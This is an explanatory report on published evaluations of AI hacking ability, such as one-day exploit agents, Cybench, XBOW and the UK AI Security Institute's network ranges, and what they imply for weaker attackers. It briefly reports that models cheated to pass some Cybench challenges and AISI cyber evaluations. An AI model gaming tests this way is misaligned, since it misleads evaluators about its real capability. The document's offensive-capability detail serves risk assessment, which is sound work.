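# What published studies of AI hacking ability imply for less-resourced attackers

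## What would count as AI helping a weaker attacker?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, to steal from it, spy through it or stop it working. Serious attacks have usually taken skilled people a lot of time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a growing share of that work. Since 2024, researchers, companies and a British government institute have been measuring how much, and they mostly report their results as the number of hacking problems a model solved out of a set.

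People disagree about whether a high score means that AI lets unskilled people break into systems or that it helps skilled attackers get more done. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, lists these as separate risks: skill uplift, where AI lets someone complete an attack task that they could not complete without it, and acceleration, where AI lets someone do faster, more cheaply or more often what they could already do.

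The word "uplift" alone doesn't show which of these a writer means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some competing uses. RAND, an American research organisation, has used the word for any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no people.

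### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for doing so. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems still have, often because their owners have not installed the fix, or patch. Security agencies tend to call these "n-day" vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number and a short description. An AI system that starts from a CVE description only has to turn it into a working exploit, because someone else has already found the flaw.

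Zero-days probably get too much attention. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, cites Rob Joyce, then head of a hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without them. One-days, flaws that have already been disclosed, suit an attacker short of skill because somebody else has found the flaw. They also stay open for a long time. By Smeets's figures, vendors took 150 days on average to patch a flaw in industrial control systems, and their customers then had to install the patch. Attackers move faster. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025, reports that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days.

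Researchers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". Most of these challenges involve a single target. Researchers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack needs many linked steps.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal and a browser, to work toward a goal in many steps. The scaffold is the software and instructions around the model that turn it into an agent. In DeepMind's tests, the scaffold passed each puzzle's description to the model, ran the commands the model wrote, returned the output, and repeated this until the model solved the puzzle or used up 30 turns. Writing a scaffold takes its own skill. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expects that the most dangerous users will come to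 differ from the rest more in their scaffolds than in the techniques they ask a model about.

### Who the weaker attackers are

A less-resourced attacker is a person, group or state with less skill, staff, money or infrastructure than the leading cyber powers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a risk study from the organisation SaferAI, uses a five-step scale that runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Lone novices, small criminal gangs and small states all fall below OC5, but they are short of different resources.

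A lone novice mainly lacks skill, but also has no help, little money, and no infrastructure, meaning the servers, domain names and accounts from which attackers run an operation. Novices are, however, free to choose their victims. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares hacking to stealing a handbag from a car. Smashing the window of some parked car on a dark street is easy, but stealing from one particular car at 2 pm, while it is moving, takes planning and information. An attacker who will accept any victim needs hardly any intelligence on targets, and Smeets thinks one hacking course is enough for such attacks.

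A small criminal group usually has some skill but too few people. It can rent infrastructure and buy tools, but the time its one good hacker spends on one victim can't be spent on another. Smeets gives stolen data as an example of this labour shortage. Gangs used to steal gigabytes of files that nobody had time to go through, and if the victim was a company in Latin America, nobody in the gang could read the language. A model can now summarise the files, so the gang learns what it can threaten to publish. Hacking puzzles would not measure that gain. The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would lift novices "from a low base".

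A small state has far more money than either, and it can recruit openly. Its problems are largely organisational. By 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command, yet relatively few had conducted operations that did any damage. Smeets argues that this is hard because a command needs five things: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Many of the people are linguists, lawyers, strategists and staff who choose targets, rather than hackers. A command also needs a cyber range to rehearse on, and Smeets puts the cost of many European ranges at a couple of million, against a billion for the US Army's. It needs intelligence on the target, which can require a person on site. The Stuxnet operation, which wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, relied partly on a Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic. A command that is legally barred from operating in peacetime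 also struggles to train its operators or keep them.

In the interview, Smeets calls unknown flaws perhaps the least important part of building such a force. An AI system that was very good at finding and exploiting them would fix one of a small state's shortages but leave several others. Smeets does say that an AI able to do a mid-level engineer's job could also write malware for a cyber command, on a scale that was impossible before, if the command had the infrastructure to test it. Expert labour is still a real constraint. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough of it among the reasons cyberattacks have rarely had broad strategic effects.

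### Stages and bottlenecks

Security specialists often divide an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the arms company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez and colleagues used it to find out which stages take the most effort. Ten of Google's offensive security experts assessed thirteen high-impact attacks between them, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a median Google expert would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

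| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses a target and studies its people and systems | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets these to the target, for example by email | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to gain access | 10% | 4 |
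| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Keeps a channel open to the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 18% | 5 |

The last row includes one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and falls to 11% without it. Staying undetected has no row of its own because attackers have to do it at most stages of the chain. An attacker may get in and then lose all access because a carelessly run command channel gets them detected.

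Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI matters most where it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap. On their averages, halving the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of an attack by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%, even if the model seemed impressive at that task. High costs have also kept weaker attackers out of complex operations, so a sharp drop in cost at the right stage could bring in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

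The survey estimated what the work would cost a Google professional, though, which limits what we can infer from it about weaker attackers. A novice may never manage to write an exploit, however long they try, and may be unable to complete a stage that takes the professional an afternoon. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, allowed for this by forecasting gains separately for each type of attacker. It forecast that novices would gain a lot in phishing, from a low base, and nothing in lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others on the same network. These forecasts covered the following two years and were based on analysts' judgement rather than a trial.

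The same argument works with chances of success in place of costs. Murray and colleagues model an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. A hypothetical novice might have a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 10% chance at a fifth. The chance of completing all five is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 6.6%. If AI made one easy step certain, the overall chance would rise to 7.3%, whereas if it raised the chance at the hard step to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 33%.

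Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or plant malicious software, offers a real case. Language models write fluent emails, which could have caused a surge in phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) looked for one. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in 2023. An industry group's count rose slowly until March of that year and then fell sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain registration service. Writing the email was probably not what limited attackers. However, Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the new tools, and such early figures cannot rule that out.

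### Putting a number on the help

For a given task and a person of skill *s*, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift(*s*) = P(success with AI, *s*) − P(success without AI, *s*)

People with and without AI must get the same task and the same amount of time. Those without AI should also keep their search engines and manuals, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Otherwise, the comparison overstates how much the AI helps.

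Even with both probabilities in hand, it can be unclear who gained more. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3 | about 3.9 |
| Experts | 60% | 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |

Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on how the gain is measured. Novices' success rate rises from 10% to 30%, and experts' rises from 60% to 90%. Experts gain more in percentage points, 30 against 20. Novices gain more by ratio, because their rate triples while the experts' rises by half. Experts also gain more in odds, the number of successes per failure. Their odds multiply by 6, from 3 successes for every 2 failures to 9 for every 1, while novices' odds multiply by about 3.9, from 1 for every 9 to 3 for every 7.

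Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. When the success rate without AI is zero, the ratio has no finite value, and they propose treating that case as a "novel-capability flag": AI has made someone a possible threat who wasn't one before. This is the clearest form of skill uplift. But the flag applies equally to a rise from 0 to 1% and a rise from 0 to 90%, and in a small trial a success rate of zero may only mean that too few people tried.

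The gain in percentage points is the better starting place for estimating harm, because one can multiply it by the number of people. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts made one attempt each, AI would add 200 successes among the novices and 15 among the experts at the invented rates. The 15 might still be more worrying if experts attack better-defended targets. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly says of biological threats that states may gain less in relative terms, since they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain can matter more in the hands of specialists with advanced laboratories.

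Acceleration has to be measured in other ways, such as by hours, money or the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attacks separately from the chance that each one succeeds. Across their nine attack scenarios, they found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, though their figures are estimates by experts and by language models simulating experts. Time limits can also make acceleration look like skill uplift. Suppose a test allows eight hours, and a participant needs twelve hours alone but six with AI. That participant fails without AI and passes with it, even though AI only made the work faster.

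### From a test of AI alone to a claim about people

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for measurements of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. There are trials with people, such as the one Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran for RAND in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, and many tests of AI alone. A test of AI alone measures how likely an agent is to succeed without human help, which is neither term of the uplift formula.

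To estimate how well a person of skill *s* would do with the agent, one has to assume that they would do at least as well as the agent does alone. They would have to get access to the model, set up the scaffold, state the goal, get past any refusals and recognise success. Estimating how well they would do without AI requires either testing people without it or guessing.

Suppose the assumption holds and an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks unaided. Novices who solve 10% on their own would then gain at least 30 percentage points by letting the agent do everything. Experts who already solve 60% would not be guaranteed any gain, because theirs would depend on how well they work with the agent. A high score for AI alone is therefore more relevant to novices than to experts, as long as the novices can operate the agent, which they may not be able to do. If a trial found that novices with AI solved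 only 30% of the tasks, as in the invented table, they would be getting in the agent's way or failing to start it.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) state in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that their conclusion about people without expertise assumes those people can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is a modest requirement, but where a result depended on a scaffold that specialists built or hints they supplied, a novice would need those too.

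Acceleration assumes instead that the attacker would otherwise have done the same work by hand, and that running the agent and checking its output takes less time. If an agent finishes a one-day job in an hour, but the attacker then spends a day checking whether the exploit works, the agent has saved no time.

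## How much did the best-known hacking results depend on experts?

An agent's success rate does not measure the work that people did before the agent started and after it stopped. That work was considerable in three well-known results: an agent that exploited published flaws, a set of competition puzzles called Cybench, and an AI system that topped a ranking of bug hunters.

### Exploiting published flaws

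For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including websites, a Python package and a tool for running software containers. They rebuilt each vulnerable system in a sandbox, gave ten models five tries at each flaw, and checked by hand whether the attacks had worked. Their agent added only 91 lines of code to an existing framework and had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, file editing and web search.

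Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five tries. That rate is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Single tries succeeded 40% of the time, which matters more if a first failure might alert the victim. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none of the flaws. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%).

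Fang and colleagues also estimated the cost of a successful exploit. A run took $3.52 in model fees on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80. They compared this with $25 for an expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They meant this as a rough estimate. It leaves out the work of writing the agent and its prompt, rebuilding the systems and checking the results, and a real attacker would also have to find a victim who hadn't installed the patch. The $8.80 is also an average over flaws of very different difficulty, and the cost of a success is unknown for the two that GPT-4 never exploited.

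The comparison with an expert's wage also assumes that the attacker would otherwise have needed an expert. Rohlf (2024) gave reasons to doubt this in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the official US vulnerability database and mostly a few lines long. He argued that the agent, which could search the web, was probably finding other people's exploits and running them. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. He could not check further because Fang and colleagues had published no code, prompts or outputs. OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts publicly, but they offered to share them on request.

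Of the 15 flaws, 11 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. The answers to those nine are therefore unlikely to have come from its training data. Rohlf's objection still applies, because an agent with web search can look up an exploit that someone posted last week.

Two other results weaken Rohlf's argument somewhat. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and he found public exploits for 11, so it exploited at least two for which he reported none. The nine models that failed also had web search, so using a public exploit was evidently not trivial for a model at the time. But the runs without CVE descriptions support him, because GPT-4 correctly identified five of the flaws and exploited only one. A model that could write its own exploits once it knew the flaw would probably have exploited more, although a CVE description may contain details that the agent hadn't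 worked out.

On balance, the study is weak evidence of skill uplift. A novice who could set up the agent could probably also have found a public exploit with a search engine and run its few lines of code. The agent's advantage was that it could keep doing this for one flaw after another, which is acceleration. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was useful for this kind of automation. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, he had also criticised the group's previous paper for not comparing its agent with existing hacking tools. For this study, Fang and colleagues did try two free vulnerability scanners, which found nothing, but several of the flaws were of a kind that the scanners could not handle.

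### Taking away the published answers

The same group then tested flaws that the agents knew nothing about. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in March 2026) used 14 web flaws disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers withheld the descriptions and made sure that the agents did not look the flaws up online, which deals with Rohlf's main objection. The flaws were zero-days only for the agents, since people had already found and published all of them.

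Zhu and colleagues built a team of agents instead of using just one. A planning agent explored the website, and a manager agent chose among six others, most of which specialized in one type of flaw or one tool. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries. It succeeded in 18% of single tries, 4.3 times the rate of one GPT-4 agent working without a description. Dividing the $4.39 cost of a try by the 18% success rate, as before, gives about $24.40 per success, compared with an estimated $75 for an expert.

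Most of the improvement came from Zhu and colleagues' design. They gathered five or six documents for each specialist agent, and removing the documents lowered the single-try success rate by a factor of 2.1. Replacing the specialists with a generic agent lowered it by the same factor, and removing the planning structure lowered it by a factor of 13. The researchers also adapted the prompts to each flaw, supplying details such as a user account where the attack needed one. In one published example, the agent used a supplied login to reach the site's administration page. A novice attacking a real website would not usually have that login, and would not have had the agent team either, because the researchers kept their code private.

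By 2026 the models needed much less of this support. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models could work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixed and then write an exploit. Attackers have long done this, but it takes scarce skills and has often taken weeks. The models had a command line and a text editor but no internet access, so they could not copy a published exploit.

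Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. It finished the first within an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Working from 21 Windows patches without source code, it also built 8 exploits that give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model built two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

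Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but they did not test such a person. Anthropic's specialists chose the flaws, set up the test machines, prepared the comparison of old and new Windows code, and built graders that caught false successes. This preparation included no instructions for writing an exploit, and much of it is routine work with standard tools. Experts contributed much less than they had two years earlier, when GPT-4 needed documents and specialist agents.

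An attacker would have had more to do after the exploit was finished. The Firefox exploits ran against a standalone version of the JavaScript engine, without the full browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the victim's machine. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as remaining work.

Attackers would also have had trouble getting the same access, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners and tested its public models with their safeguards switched off. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites estimates that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.5 built no exploits and Opus 4.6 built one, so an attacker relying on GLM 5.2 would probably have got little from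 those patches. Epoch AI thought Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was likely somewhat better.

### Cybench

It is hard to say how difficult the attacks on real software were, because the researchers had picked the flaws. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used a better measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team had needed for each challenge. Its 40 capture-the-flag challenges came from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and the times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

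This scale is more objective than the points organisers assign before a contest, and it predicted the models' performance well. But like the Google experts' cost estimates, it does not show how long a novice would need.

The agent ran on a version of Linux made for security testing and had 15 turns to find the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges of the eight models, 7 of 40 (17.5%). GPT-4o solved 12.5%. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

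Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with guidance from someone who knew the solution. They split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contained the login details, and asked the agent these in order, ending with the flag itself. With guidance, four of the eight models found the flag in more challenges, three in fewer, and one in the same number. The average gain was 1.25 percentage points, or half a challenge. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, and that of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, rose from 7.5% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 17.5% to 15%.

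Guidance did help the models solve some harder challenges. With it, GPT-4o solved one that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes. With a more flexible terminal and three tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. The guided runs also allowed five turns for every question, so the extra turns may explain part of the improvement. Only someone who already understood a challenge could have written its guiding questions. Zhang and colleagues released their code and data, so a novice could have reproduced the unguided scores, but the unguided agent solved only the easier challenges.

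Those scores are now out of date. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the same company that anyone could download for free. The gpt-oss score was nearly three times the best model's score in 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the challenges it was given, in each of ten tries, and said that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models. *CT0* (2026), published in October, reports that the best system solved 28 of 33 challenges, with three tries at each. The two results aren't directly comparable because the subsets and limits differ, but both leave little room for improvement.

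Some of the rise may not reflect skill. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examined 23 Cybench challenges and found that on five of them, every pass under ordinary instructions came from cheating. One was Robust CBC, which had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The problem resembles the one Rohlf raised about web search. An agent that gets the flag without solving the puzzle earns the same point as one that does, but the shortcut may be useless against a real system.

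A real increase in skill would still matter to novices, because the newer models can work through the steps without guidance. But solving puzzles takes far less skill than getting through the simulated networks on which the British government's institute later tested agents.

### XBOW

XBOW, a security company, tested its AI system on real websites through HackerOne, with the owners' permission. HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and often pay a bounty for each one. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points once the company confirms it (HackerOne calls this "triaged") or fixes the flaw. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with that company's usual payments. The main ranking is based on reputation points, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, and users can filter it by country and period.

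In June 2025 XBOW announced that its system had reached first place in the US ranking. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced in August that the system had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. The system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the June announcement, and XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of almost all of them.

| Outcome | Reports | Points per report, before any bounty |
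|---|---|---|
| Resolved: the company fixed the flaw | 130 | 7 |
| Triaged: confirmed but not yet fixed | 303 | 7, provisionally |
| Duplicate: already reported | 208 | Usually 0 or 2 |
| Informative: noted, with no fix planned | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | None yet |

According to the same announcement, companies had confirmed or fixed 433 of the reports, about two in five. That doesn't support its claim that companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Some of the other reports still described real flaws. A duplicate usually means that somebody else reported the flaw first, and many of the "informative" reports concerned types of flaw that the company's rules excluded. Neither distinction would matter to an attacker as long as the flaw still worked.

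The ranking is a better measure of how much a hacker finds than of how hard the flaws were to find. Under HackerOne's rules, one report with the highest class of bounty earns 7 + 50 = 57 points, while four reports with the lowest class earn 4 × (7 + 10) = 68. A system that can scan thousands of websites at once can therefore outrank a highly skilled human who finds a few deep flaws. HackerOne admitted in *Expanding Reputation* that reputation sometimes obscured "quality over quantity", and added a separate score, from 0 to 50, for the average size of a hacker's bounties. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins put XBOW's score at around 17 and said that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact.

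Many of the flaws were still serious. Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of them critical and 242 high, together about a third of those they rated. One of them was a previously unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, which affected more than 2,000 machines.

XBOW describes the system as fully autonomous, which is fair for the steps between choosing a website and producing a report. Before that, the company's staff had built software to score possible targets by their technology, their defences and how much of each site was reachable. They also curated some of the programmes' rules by hand, but one programme that banned automatic scanners still removed XBOW. After the system reported a flaw, automatic validators checked it, for instance by loading the page in a browser to see whether the attack had run. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a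 top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who worked on the system, argued for checks that do not rely on a language model. XBOW's security team then reviewed every report before submission, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools.

Specialists in security, AI and large-scale computing built XBOW. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that engineers stepped in to improve the system when a task took more than 100 attempts, and that it cost more to run than it earned in bounties. HackerOne later ranked companies separately from individuals, after complaints that a funded company was competing with people working alone.

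A novice could not have reproduced XBOW's result in 2025, and a small criminal gang would have struggled to. The result is strong evidence that AI speeds up the work of an organisation that already has experts. However, some of the human work was needed only because XBOW was following the rules. Criminals do not need to read a programme's policy or have their findings reviewed before using them. They would still need the target scoring and the validators, or someone willing to rent them a system with both.

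## What can AI do unaided in the UK government's tests, and who can use it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking ability of leading AI models since November 2023. It gives them short tasks like the puzzles in Cybench, and whole simulated networks to attack.

### Tasks graded by human experience

Each short task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them. It uses 70 of its 96 tasks for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the number at each level.

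| Level | What a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, and the best models succeeded about 50% of the time two years later. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news.

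The grade describes the task, so a novice whose model completes a task graded at ten years' experience may be no more skilled than before. AISI's tasks come with a target, a goal and a way of telling whether the attempt worked. In a real attack, an expert also has to choose the target, notice when a result looks wrong and judge whether anyone is watching.

An agent that completes a task alone still gives skill uplift to a novice who can run it, but its performance depends partly on who set it up. AISI's specialists spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as much text processing as an unimproved one. AISI separately commissioned RAND to run a trial with people of different skill levels.

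### Time horizons

AISI also measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses an 80% success rate to define time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The earlier *Trends Report* used a 50% success rate, and by that measure the best models had time horizons of over an hour by mid-2025.

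Which threshold matters more depends on the attack. If an attacker needs five tasks in a row to work, an agent that succeeds at each 80% of the time will complete the chain 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 50% per task, it will do so only 3% of the time. But an attacker who can try a single task three times may find the 50% agent good enough, because at least one try will work 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which probably overstates the benefit of retrying, since an agent that fails once may well fail again for the same reason.

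In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The two estimates partly cover different periods. The newer one starts in late 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, while the trend in the *Trends Report* goes back to 2023. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

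Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI had timed only a few people on these long tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five. A model that never fails at the longest task would get the same score whether its horizon was 15 hours or 100.

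AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to compare old and new models on equal terms. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, and GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time. An attacker would have no reason to stop there, so the published horizons understate what a patient attacker could achieve. But the horizons could also be too high, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, the same problem that affected some Cybench scores.

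### Simulated networks with a planted route

Models were slower to manage whole attacks than single tasks. In one cyber range that AISI used in 2025, the attack had nine stages. Models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, gave it access to the network at the start and left the network undefended. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. By May, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a newer version of it had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete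 a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results showed that a model could carry a plan through dozens of steps, but not whether it could get through a network whose owners had tried to secure it.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and experts from the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and the builders did not deliberately include an attack path. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path by itself.

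AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the models' times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost in model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
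| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fault in AISI's equipment ended the twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it and includes no human attackers.

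The two Astra models went beyond known attacks by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. The models had no internet access, so they could not have looked up someone else's exploit during the run, which Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024.

A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, and a novice who cannot break in has no use for an agent that is good at the later steps. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

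A more serious limit is that the network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and throwing them out. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team a lot of time to react. Some evidence also suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at hacking. The security company Irregular tested two of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% on evading detection, against 85% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was thus hardly better at staying hidden than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it solved every completed run of Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

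Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but "hardened" can mean different things. Zero Energy was well designed, but no one was monitoring it, it was smaller than most company networks, and it had no cloud systems or real users. Its small size gave the models less to search but also fewer ways through.

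Even with these limits, Zero Energy is the strongest result so far for an AI system attacking a network alone. It matters for unskilled attackers because the models received only a general goal, with no hints, documents or list of steps. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone, and AISI judged that its results supported that rating. OpenAI's definition also includes the term "end-to-end", which is slightly generous here given the unintended foothold. Twelve successes on one network show that the model is reliable on that network, but not what share of real networks it could successfully attack.

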